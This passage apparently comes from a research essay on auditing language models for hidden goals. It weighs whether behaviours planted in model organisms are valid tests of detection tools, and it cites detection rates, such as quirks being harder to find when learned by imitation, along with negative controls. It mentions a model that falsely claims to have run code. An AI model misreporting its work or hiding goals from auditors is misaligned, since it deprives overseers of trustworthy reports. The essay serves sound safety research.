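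Two other changes had clearer effects. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers added them during a model's normal training instead of afterwards. They were also harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. The tool identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these imitators, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models.

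The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model damaged by having a behaviour planted in it may be a harder test than a normal one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

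Researchers can best answer the objection by planting goals in different ways and reporting the full range of detection rates, as with rival baselines. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this for tests of tools that read a model's internal activity. A method that finds a goal only when it is planted in one way is probably detecting the planting rather than the goal. Failures are also informative, because a method that misses easy planted goals is unlikely to find harder natural ones.

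Researchers can also test methods on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. It produced none of the effect for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. These results are encouraging, but Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Nobody knows for certain why the model makes these claims, so the test shows only that the method can find a natural behaviour, not that it can explain one.

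The objection applies less to negative controls, because an agent can make innocent mistakes without special training. The company can give an ordinary agent a hidden penalty or a misleading price list and count how often investigators accuse it. In the calculation above, if natural goals were half as easy to detect as planted ones, the probability would fall from 55% to 38%. If instead the false alarm rate were 5% rather than 1%, the probability would fall from 55% to 20%.
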